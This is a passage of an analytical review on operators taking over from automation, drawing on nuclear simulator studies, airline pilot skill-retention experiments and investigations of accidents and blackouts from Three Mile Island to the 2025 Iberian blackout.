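If operators struggle because they can't see what the automation is doing, a display that shows them might help. Designers call this automation transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators.

The first two experiments concerned automation of individual parts of the plant, including controllers that regulate power, temperature or pressure, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a set order. Displays that showed what this automation was doing improved operators' performance. In the third experiment, software took over running the plant by carrying out procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did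 not find the same benefits there.

One possible explanation is that the two kinds of display provide different information. A display that shows a controller opening a valve further and further would reveal the leak in Bainbridge's tank, and the operator needs to know the valve's position anyway. To follow software that executes procedures, she also needs to know why it chose this procedure, which conditions it has checked and what it will do next. She might have to work through the procedure herself to judge whether the software is right, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

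The contrast could also have arisen because the third display was badly designed or because crews needed longer to get used to such unfamiliar automation. It comes from separate experiments, so it does not prove that transparency works for one kind of automation and fails for the other. A direct test would give the same crews both kinds of automation, with and without the extra displays, and make each kind fail.

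Evidence from other settings gives little reason to think the third result was a fluke. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for displaying the goals, reasoning and predictions of software agents, mostly in simulated military tasks. More information only sometimes improved performance, and effects on awareness were small or absent. The results were also hard to compare because researchers had built very different displays from the same framework.

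This matters for AI tools because an AI agent that diagnoses a fault and works through a response is more like the procedure software than a level controller. Its owner can't assume that a panel explaining the agent's reasoning will keep operators ready to take over, and would have to test whether crews with the panel notice the agent's mistakes sooner and recover better from them.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

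In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation during a simulated nuclear emergency procedure, focusing on workload and trust. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a new facility for such comparisons and attributes interest in more automation to the economics of advanced reactors.

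The Halden researchers have moved to a compact simulator of a small modular reactor. In the experiments Skraaning outlined in October 2024, operators work alone while automation masks a fault, operates toward its own goals without detecting the fault, or counteracts another automatic system. The researchers aim to find out how much these systemic failures harm performance and then test remedies. The results should help show whether the 2024 classification matters in practice. But the experiments rely on the simulator's built-in automation, so they may not reveal whether a crew with less automation would have coped better.

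A decisive experiment would need crews that had worked with either a low or a high degree of procedure automation long enough to be used to it. Researchers would first measure how quickly and accurately the crews did routine work. Each crew would then face one failure without warning. For some crews the software would become unavailable, for others it would recommend a plausible but wrong step, and for the rest a plant fault would stop the software. During the failure, researchers would ask short questions about the current state of the plant, such as whether a valve was open, and about what the crew expected to happen next.

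Every crew would then repeat the takeover after being told exactly what was about to fail, which would help to separate lost awareness from lost skill. Practice could account for some of any improvement, so another group could get the same briefing before its first attempt.

The routine-failure trade-off predicts that the crews with high automation will do better in routine work and worse in all three kinds of failure. If they did worse only when the software gave wrong advice, both sides would be partly right, because the trade-off would exist among professionals but only for that kind of failure. If they did no worse in any of the three, Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism would have much stronger support than it has now.

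The obstacle is finding enough crews. A crew can be surprised for the first time only once, so researchers would have to compare different crews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, they would need about 17 crews in each group, or 102 for the six combinations of automation and failure. A difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 per group, or 384 in total. Researchers are unlikely to be able to test that many at a single research simulator, but plants already send their crews to simulators for refresher training, so several companies could run the same scenario there and pool the results.

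They would also have to agree beforehand how large a decline would matter. One commentator on the 2024 article recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the results favour no effect over the predicted effect, whereas a conventional test can only fail to find an effect. Skraaning and Jamieson were open to this but warned that the result can depend on researchers' starting assumptions, which is another reason for both sides to settle those in advance.

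A smaller version with two groups and one failure, the plausible wrong step, would test the failure that matters most for software that advises operators. It would need about 34 crews, more than four times as many as in the 2002 experiment. To measure skill decay too, researchers would have to retest some of the crews after they had worked with the automation for months, and compare them with crews that had kept doing the procedure by hand.

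## Tests of working airline pilots

Airline pilots are easier to test in large numbers than control room crews. Licensing standards define how precisely pilots must fly, airlines log their hours and landings, and pilots already visit certified simulators several times a year. Researchers can therefore have dozens of working pilots fly the same manoeuvre and compare each pilot's performance with how much they have practised recently.

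Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines over about five hours in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying and navigating without one. Unlike Bainbridge's later generations of operators, these pilots once had the skills being tested.

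### Control by hand

Casner and colleagues removed the automation in stages. In the first condition, the autopilot flew the route. In the next, pilots flew by hand with an automatic throttle and a flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. In the last, they switched off all three aids and flew by the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. The flight management computer supplied the route throughout.

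The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. To save time, pilots used the autopilot only for the arrival.

| Part of the flight | Errors with autopilot | Errors by hand with flight director | Errors by hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
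| Arrival | 5 of 144 | 16 of 144 | 13 of 144 |
| Approach | – | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach | – | 3 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

Only two of the pilots said they ever practised on raw data to keep their skills sharp, yet Casner and colleagues judged these skills "mostly intact". The approach results support that judgement, since the few pilots who left the correct path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The results for the missed approach, the climb away from an abandoned landing, support it less well. Pilots missed their assigned speed there in 12 of 32 cases on raw data, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The article's text reverses these two conditions, but its table and odds ratio agree with each other.) No group of pilots who regularly flew on raw data took the same test, so it is unknown how many of the errors came from lack of practice and how many from a busy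 manoeuvre.

The researchers had expected hand control to last. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments in a simulator, then retested them after four months without practice. The trainees had forgotten a good deal of the procedures but lost only a little precision in controlling the aircraft, too little to matter in operation. Airline pilots don't take a complete break like this. They spend their working days watching a computer navigate, which might maintain their mental skills if they follow its work closely.

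### Keeping track of the flight

Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer. None of the pilots ever practised this.

The pilots still knew how to use the equipment. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more, three went below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors.

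The pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities (17 percent) when navigating without the computer, and 34 in 336 (10 percent) when flying on raw data. This difference in error rates between mental and manual skills is smaller than the article's summary suggests, though the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. The errors differed more in size. Pilots who missed an assigned altitude missed it by an average of 4,686 feet when navigating without the computer, and by 732 feet during the raw-data arrival.

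These errors are hard to classify as either lost skill or lost awareness. The pilots often did not know where they were, which is poor situation awareness. But they knew from the start that they would have to navigate for themselves, so the automation had not put them out of the loop partway through the flight. Their skill at working out the aircraft's position without a moving map had apparently faded. A good briefing would have told them their position, but they would have been lost again a few minutes later.

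Researchers at Iowa State University studied a mental skill of this kind. They taught 46 students to plan flights by working out headings, speeds and fuel with a circular slide rule, then tested them in five sessions two weeks apart. All the students used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, some kept using it, some used an automated version on a tablet, and some alternated.

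| Method in the middle three sessions | Students | Correct answers, first session | Correct answers, last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Automated version | 16 | 77% | 37% |

Students who had used the automated version lost about twice as much as those who had kept using the slide rule, and they found the last session more demanding than the first. But every group did some flight planning during the eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether the software preserved any skill. The students probably hadn't learned the method very well. Even the slide-rule group got worse, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

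The same researchers interviewed six pilots, who preferred to let software do exact calculations but wanted to keep the ability to estimate. A pilot who can no longer estimate how much fuel a flight needs may not notice that someone has typed in the wrong distance.

### Three faults without a warning

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of failed instruments. They then made the altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and blocked the sensors that supply every airspeed reading in the cockpit. Unreliable airspeed readings also began the sequence of events that led to the crash of Air France 447 in 2009. The pilots could have found correct altitude and heading readings elsewhere in the cockpit.

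| What the 16 pilots did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but most still strayed from their altitude during the altimeter fault. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed, as did seven of the 11 who did. At least nine pilots both diagnosed the fault and strayed, so they either diagnosed it too late or kept following an instrument they had reason to distrust. In the airspeed fault, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had four or more stall warnings, and one had 13.

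The copilot was working with the researchers and had instructions not to point out anything unusual. On a real flight, a colleague might have spoken up about the other altimeter. The results therefore describe what one pilot can do alone, and a crew would probably do better.

Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. With so few pilots, a real benefit could have gone undetected. Casner and colleagues offer another explanation, that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures and leave pilots no better prepared for anything else.

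### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20.0 percent of the answers when the autopilot was flying, 11.7 percent when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent when they flew by hand on raw data. One purpose of cockpit automation is to free pilots to think ahead, but they evidently spent some of the freed attention on unrelated thoughts. Pilots may have more of these thoughts on an ordinary night flight, without an experimenter questioning them.

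Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76), but they did not make more hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots who habitually stop following an automated flight may lose the mental skills they would need without the automation.

The correlations fit that idea but can't establish it. A pilot who was tired that day, or less able to begin with, might both daydream and make mistakes. Some navigation errors could also have happened without any loss of skill, if a pilot's mind was wandering when the aircraft reached a turning point. That explains errors during the airspeed fault less well, because a stall warning would interrupt most people's daydreaming. The strength of the link is also very uncertain, since with 16 pilots a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value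 anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. A better test would be to encourage some pilots to follow the automation actively for a year or two, then compare their skills with their colleagues'.

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) models skill as declining exponentially and wrongly cites the study by Casner and colleagues for a loss of about 30 percent in cognitive skills after four months without practice. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and measured no such loss. Leonidov may have combined two unrelated figures from their article, the four-month break in the 1971 experiment and the "roughly 30%" of the variation in navigation errors that wandering thoughts accounted for. At the mistaken rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's minimum of 80 percent of the original skill after about two and a half months, but that figure is not a sound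 basis for an airline's training interval.

### How much recent practice counts

For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots, a large enough sample to look for a link between practice and hand-flying skill. Straight after a licence check, each pilot flew an approach and a missed approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated 78 percent of the performances as desirable and 22 percent as tolerable but notably weaker.

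Total flying hours had no reliable relationship with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Long experience of less automated aircraft was not linked to how closely pilots kept to the intended path or speed.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than practice over a whole career. Recent practice had statistically significant links with 12 measures and career practice with six, but the reported p-values imply one-tailed tests for recent practice and stricter two-tailed tests for career practice. With two-tailed tests for both, only five of the 12 links would remain significant. One of these five, the link with steady speed, is the best evidence in the thesis that recent practice helps.

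Pilots with less recent practice also made stronger control movements, as expected from Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge's evidence compared experts with novices, but all of Ebbatson's pilots were qualified professionals. However, as Ebbatson points out, pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, so the most skilful may also practise most.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 short-haul and long-haul pilots whom one European airline's roster department had picked at random. In the task, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud, and the pilots had to follow the airport's radio guidance beams down to the runway by hand. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the task and the groups in more detail.

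| Group | Pilots | Average landings in past 30 days | Average years since flight school | Average total flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

Comparing these groups can separate the effect of recent practice from that of time since training. The short-haul captains had left flight school about six years earlier than the long-haul first officers, but they were landing about seven times as often. Across all four groups, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul best predicted precision, and that long-haul pilots were less precise. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than years since flight school or total hours did.

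The remaining alternative explanation is that the aircraft account for some of the difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots. Short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. However, Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers expected pilots to be able to fly both with similar precision. The airline could test this explanation by giving some A340 pilots extra landings and comparing them with A340 colleagues who kept their usual schedule.

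### How skills can be both intact and eroded

Casner and colleagues describe pilots' hand-flying skills as mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that these skills erode. Much of the disagreement comes from the two teams using different thresholds for what counts as a problem.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably drawn from the same 126 pilots. By a measure that combines the size and variability of errors, the captains strayed more than twice as far from the guidance beams as the first officers. But the captains' maximum deviation above the ideal glide path averaged 0.8 of a dot on the cockpit display, within the licensing limit of one dot. Casner and colleagues recorded an error only when the deviation reached the end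 of the scale, which is beyond one dot. By that standard, a typical long-haul captain would have made no error, even though the captains were clearly less precise than the first officers, who landed every other day.

An average can also hide the pilots of most concern, those who exceed the licensing limit. Seven of the 27 captains, about a quarter, did so at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time, so these counts are weaker evidence of erosion than the averages are. The first officers in this comparison were also 20 years younger on average than the captains, a problem that the four-group design largely avoids.

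The choice of pilots may also have contributed. Casner and colleagues relied on volunteers, who may be more confident of their flying than most pilots. The roster department assigned the European pilots to the experiment as part of their duties, except for two volunteers who replaced sick colleagues.

In the summary of the thesis, Ebbatson reports "poor manual flying performance" by a significant proportion of the pilots, but in the results chapter describes the weaker 22 percent as tolerable. All of them had just passed a licence check. Whether a loss of precision affects takeover readiness depends on how much precision the event requires. A pilot who has become half as precise can still land safely on a calm day with a long runway, but may have no margin for error in a strong crosswind with one engine out.

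### Misunderstanding the automation

Some takeovers go wrong because the pilot misunderstands what the automation will do, and practice at hand-flying does not correct this. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, measured such misunderstandings in 20 airline pilots, who each flew an hour-long simulated trip in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown automated airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300.

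The aircraft's automation has many modes, each with its own rules for controlling height, speed or direction, and it can change mode without a command from the pilot. A pilot who doesn't know which mode is active or what it will do next can experience an automation surprise. Sarter and Woods built situations into the flight that would expose gaps in this knowledge, and asked questions during the flight.

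Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the thrust levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers prompted them, three of these realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. One of the four who answered correctly did not know why the step was necessary.

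The pilots were only describing what they would do, so the result overstates how many would fail in practice. Some would feel the levers move and react, but not until they were on the runway trying to stop the aircraft.

The researchers also asked the pilots how to switch off the automatic approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know how. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. A pilot who tried the wrong method first would have less time to avoid a possible collision.

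When the signal for the vertical path failed, the related symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, which was a lapse in awareness. Better knowledge of the modes would not have helped them see that the symbols were missing, but an explicit warning might have.

Experience reduced the mistakes that everyday flying reveals. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, but forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience taught pilots much less about rare situations, because a pilot can fly for years with a few familiar modes and never meet the case that would expose the gap. Sarter and Woods also found signs of overconfidence. One pilot commented after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such pilots had probably never understood that part of the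 automation, so their problem was not skill decay.

The pilots were paid volunteers using automation from more than 30 years ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common these gaps are today. In a later full-mission simulation of the more advanced Airbus A320, pilots still made mode errors and experienced automation surprises, and there seemed to be more situations in which they could intervene late or not at all. The researchers thought this might be because the aircraft's systems acted more independently and were more closely linked.

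### From the cockpit to the control room

The findings on hand-flying apply least to control rooms, because operators seldom steer a process from second to second. Exceptions include regulating feedwater by hand and running a distillation column after advanced process control has failed. The long-haul results are a warning for these tasks, because pilots who still landed two or three times a month were less precise than short-haul pilots, and an operator may go much longer without controlling the process by hand.

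The navigation errors are more relevant. A pilot using a chart has to work out where the aircraft is, find the next step and notice when it is due, which is much like following a procedure during a plant fault. Some operators in the AP1000 experiment had similar trouble when the software that tracked their place in the procedure failed.

Control room operators also depend on instruments that can give false readings. They usually have more time than a pilot approaching a stall, as well as colleagues who are free to disagree. These advantages should help, but they do not guarantee that anyone will check a second sensor or stop acting on the first. A plant could test this in its simulator by making one reading drift, disabling the alarm that would normally identify the fault, and timing how long the crew keeps relying on the reading.

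Misunderstanding of automation is probably the pilots' problem that transfers most directly to control rooms, since it depends on neither manual dexterity nor the speed of an aircraft. The Nordic turbine operators were similarly unsure what their automatic sequences would do. An instructor could easily borrow Sarter and Woods's method by pausing a simulator exercise and asking the operator what the software would do if a pump tripped now, and how she would stop it. Asking during the exercise matters because some pilots could recite how the automation worked but could not apply that knowledge in flight.

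## What accident and blackout investigations show

Sarter and Woods could ask pilots during a simulated flight what the automation would do next. Accident investigators study real emergencies, but they have to use recordings, control settings and interviews to work out afterwards what people knew. The five events below all have detailed official reports. Operators often lacked information or had never trained for the situation, but none of the investigations showed that they had lost a skill they once had.

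| Event | Time in which a different response might have limited the damage | What the operators mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More than an hour and a half | A true reading of a stuck valve, and training for the fault |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | About five hours | A true valve reading and an overview of the unit |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Nearly two hours | Alarms, and knowledge that the alarms had stopped |
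| Air France 447, 2009 | Under a minute to prevent a stall | Training for manual flight at high altitude, and recognition of the stall |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Minutes beforehand, almost none once the collapse began | Fast enough means of controlling voltage |

### Three Mile Island: overriding automation that was right

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. A relief valve had opened to let off excess pressure. It should have closed a few seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

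Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, according to *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps running.

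The operators had reasons for what they did. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates pressure. That level was rising, even though the reactor was losing water. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure. A light on the panel seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

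Some of the evidence pointed the other way, including low pressure in the reactor and a hot pipe beyond the relief valve. But the valve had leaked before the accident, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. The simulator they had trained on could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure.

This is weak evidence of skill decay. The operators applied a rule they remembered well to a situation it did not fit, and more practice on that simulator might have led them to cut the flow even sooner. They needed a direct reading of the valve's position and a better understanding of how the plant behaves when it loses water. According to Strauch, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained the accident as a normal outcome of systems so complex that operators don't know how their parts may interact.

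The accident also differed from the usual picture of a takeover because the safety system had not failed or reached its limits, and the best response was to leave it alone. Takeover readiness therefore includes being able to tell when automation is working correctly. ONR's rule that operators must not be able to defeat a correctly working safety system addresses the danger that they will override it by mistake.

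### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven in Wales and upset several process units. Operators kept one of them, the catalytic cracker, running. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from it and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1997), in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, traced the release to a debutaniser, the type of column the Lamar students learned to run. The valve that let liquid out of the column had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until it overflowed into the flare system, the pipework that carries waste gas away to be burned, where a corroded pipe broke.

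In the last eleven minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. Reading and acknowledging them at five seconds each would have occupied both operators for the whole eleven minutes, leaving no time to act on them. HSE also found that the operators' screens gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow of liquid into the column with the flow out would have made the blockage much easier to find.

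The false valve reading and the alarm flood deprived operators of information, and an operator who controlled the column by hand every day could have believed the reading too. Hands-on practice might still have helped a little, since someone used to the column might have wondered why its level did not respond to an apparently open valve, but HSE had no way to test that.

The operators could have shut the unit down at any time during those five hours. Bainbridge was fairly optimistic about slow failures, but at Milford Haven more alarms came each hour and people had less chance to think. HSE concluded that the unit should have been shut down well before the explosion. It wanted companies to train staff to judge when to shut down, which practice at running a column does not teach.

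### August 2003: nobody noticed that the alarms had stopped

Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system failed. When the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, the control room operators did not notice for almost an hour and a half.

The alarm software failed just after 14:14, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004). The screens still showed data from the grid, but no new alarms appeared. The operators usually relied on alarms to alert them to changes, so conditions seemed normal. The company's computer staff learned of a server failure at 14:41 from an automatic page. They restarted the system by about 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not check with the control room.

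Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies and other callers phoned about odd readings, but without matching alarms, the operators did not connect the reports. At about 15:42 they recognised that something was badly wrong with their computers. A fourth major line disconnected just before 16:06, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Around 50 million people lost power.

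The task force estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had no reason to consider such a drastic step while they thought the grid was operating normally.

This is the clearest of the five cases of lost situation awareness. The task force listed inadequate awareness among the main groups of causes, along with overgrown trees and a poor understanding of how weak the local grid had become. The operators may well have known how to shed load, but they didn't realize they had to.

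Complacency may have played a part, as in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence for it is indirect. The company had also given operators no independent signal of alarm failure. A display of the time since the last alarm, or a test alarm every few minutes, would have exposed the problem without requiring operators to be more vigilant.

### Air France 447: less than a minute

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC, followed by the automatic throttle. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

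According to the *Final Report on the Accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was leaving the range in which it could fly normally. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered after about a minute, but by then the wings were losing lift, and the copilot kept making mostly nose-up inputs. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three pilots ever said that the aircraft had stalled.

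Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently to the controls. For that part of the task, they had never acquired the skill, rather than losing it through decay. They also lost track of what the aircraft was doing, although its altitude readings were correct and showed a rapid descent.

The third problem was an automation surprise. The aircraft's computers treated airspeeds below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the stall warning at those speeds. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again, so lowering the nose seemed to cause the alarm. The BEA also thought the flight director, which appeared and disappeared on the displays, might have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up.

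Skill decay could also have contributed. Airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand at cruising altitude, and a pilot with more recent practice at any altitude might have made gentler movements, as Ebbatson's results suggest. But the BEA had no measurements of how well these pilots flew by hand in earlier years, so it could not say whether they had got worse. The report therefore does not support the common claim that the accident proves automation erodes flying skills.

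### Iberia: the half hour before the blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the outage as the first blackout on the European system driven by excessive voltage.

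Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line produces reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when it carries a lot. Reducing the current in a line therefore tends to raise the voltage. To lower it, Spanish operators can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

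From 12:03 to 12:08, power on the Iberian grid oscillated about 0.6 times a second. The panel traced this to unstable electronic converters in southern Spain. A slower oscillation of a familiar type, in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France applied a protocol they had agreed for such events. They cut exports to France and reconnected power lines within Spain, ten of them at 400 kilovolts by Bialek's count. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* adds that they changed how the direct-current link to France operated.

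These measures stopped the oscillations. They also spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors they would soon need.

The operators noticed the oscillations, chose the agreed response and carried it out successfully, so they were not out of the loop in the usual sense. Bialek says that the rise in voltage was no surprise either. But the response to the oscillations added to the rise in voltage, and the operators' means of controlling it were slow because they switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had reconnected some reactors by 12:32, which helped to steady the voltage, but only about 58 percent of the total capacity was in use when the voltage began to rise sharply.

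It is harder to judge whether the operators should have acted sooner. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reports that Spain's deputy prime minister, Sara Aagesen, thought earlier voltage control could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return. The panel's simulations also showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. But at 12:32 the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and Spanish rules allowed up to 435, so an operator looking at that reading would have seen no obvious emergency.

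Other information was missing or misleading. Several conventional power stations were absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. Some generators had protective devices that disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Neither the transmission company nor the local distributors could see what most rooftop solar panels were doing. Even an operator who remembered all her training would have overestimated how much voltage the grid could stand.

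### Iberia: the collapse

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, while large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect (928 megawatts) |
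| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power or none, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment.

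In the 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large disconnection, operators would have had to notice the change, rule out a passing fluctuation, and choose and connect enough shunt reactors across a whole country. The grid fell out of step 22 seconds after that disconnection, and they could have done nothing useful in that time. The collapse was the kind of failure that Bainbridge thought only automation could handle.

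Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls. It worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Bialek points out that customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers raised the voltage again. Skraaning would class this as a systemic failure.

The speed of the event also exposed a gap in how Europe's grid companies grade incidents. According to the final report, as reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. The official scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

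In this case, the Spanish control room had too little automation. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and wanted generators to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage automatically. It had no voltage problem of its own, according to Bialek, and lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's. The two grids also differed in other ways, including a lower voltage limit in Portugal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

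### Iberia: restarting the grid by hand

After the collapse, operators had to restore the grid from a shutdown, which most of them will do once in a career, if ever. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. A few, often hydroelectric, can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use one of these to energise a nearby line, connect a little demand, start another power station and continue until they have a small working grid, known as an island. At each step they have to match generation to demand closely, or the island collapses. They then synchronise the islands and join them. Where a neighbouring country still has power, they can also restore power inwards from the border.

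The eastern part of Spain's connection with France was working again by 13:35, about an hour after the blackout, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. In Portugal, two power stations started at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain reached Portugal at 18:36, and Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22. Spain's grid was not fully restored until about four in the morning, more than fifteen hours after the collapse.

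This was a full takeover, and operators had hours to carry it out. It also resembles the start-up tasks that the Bochum students soon forgot, so if skill decay mattered at any point on 28 April, it was probably here.

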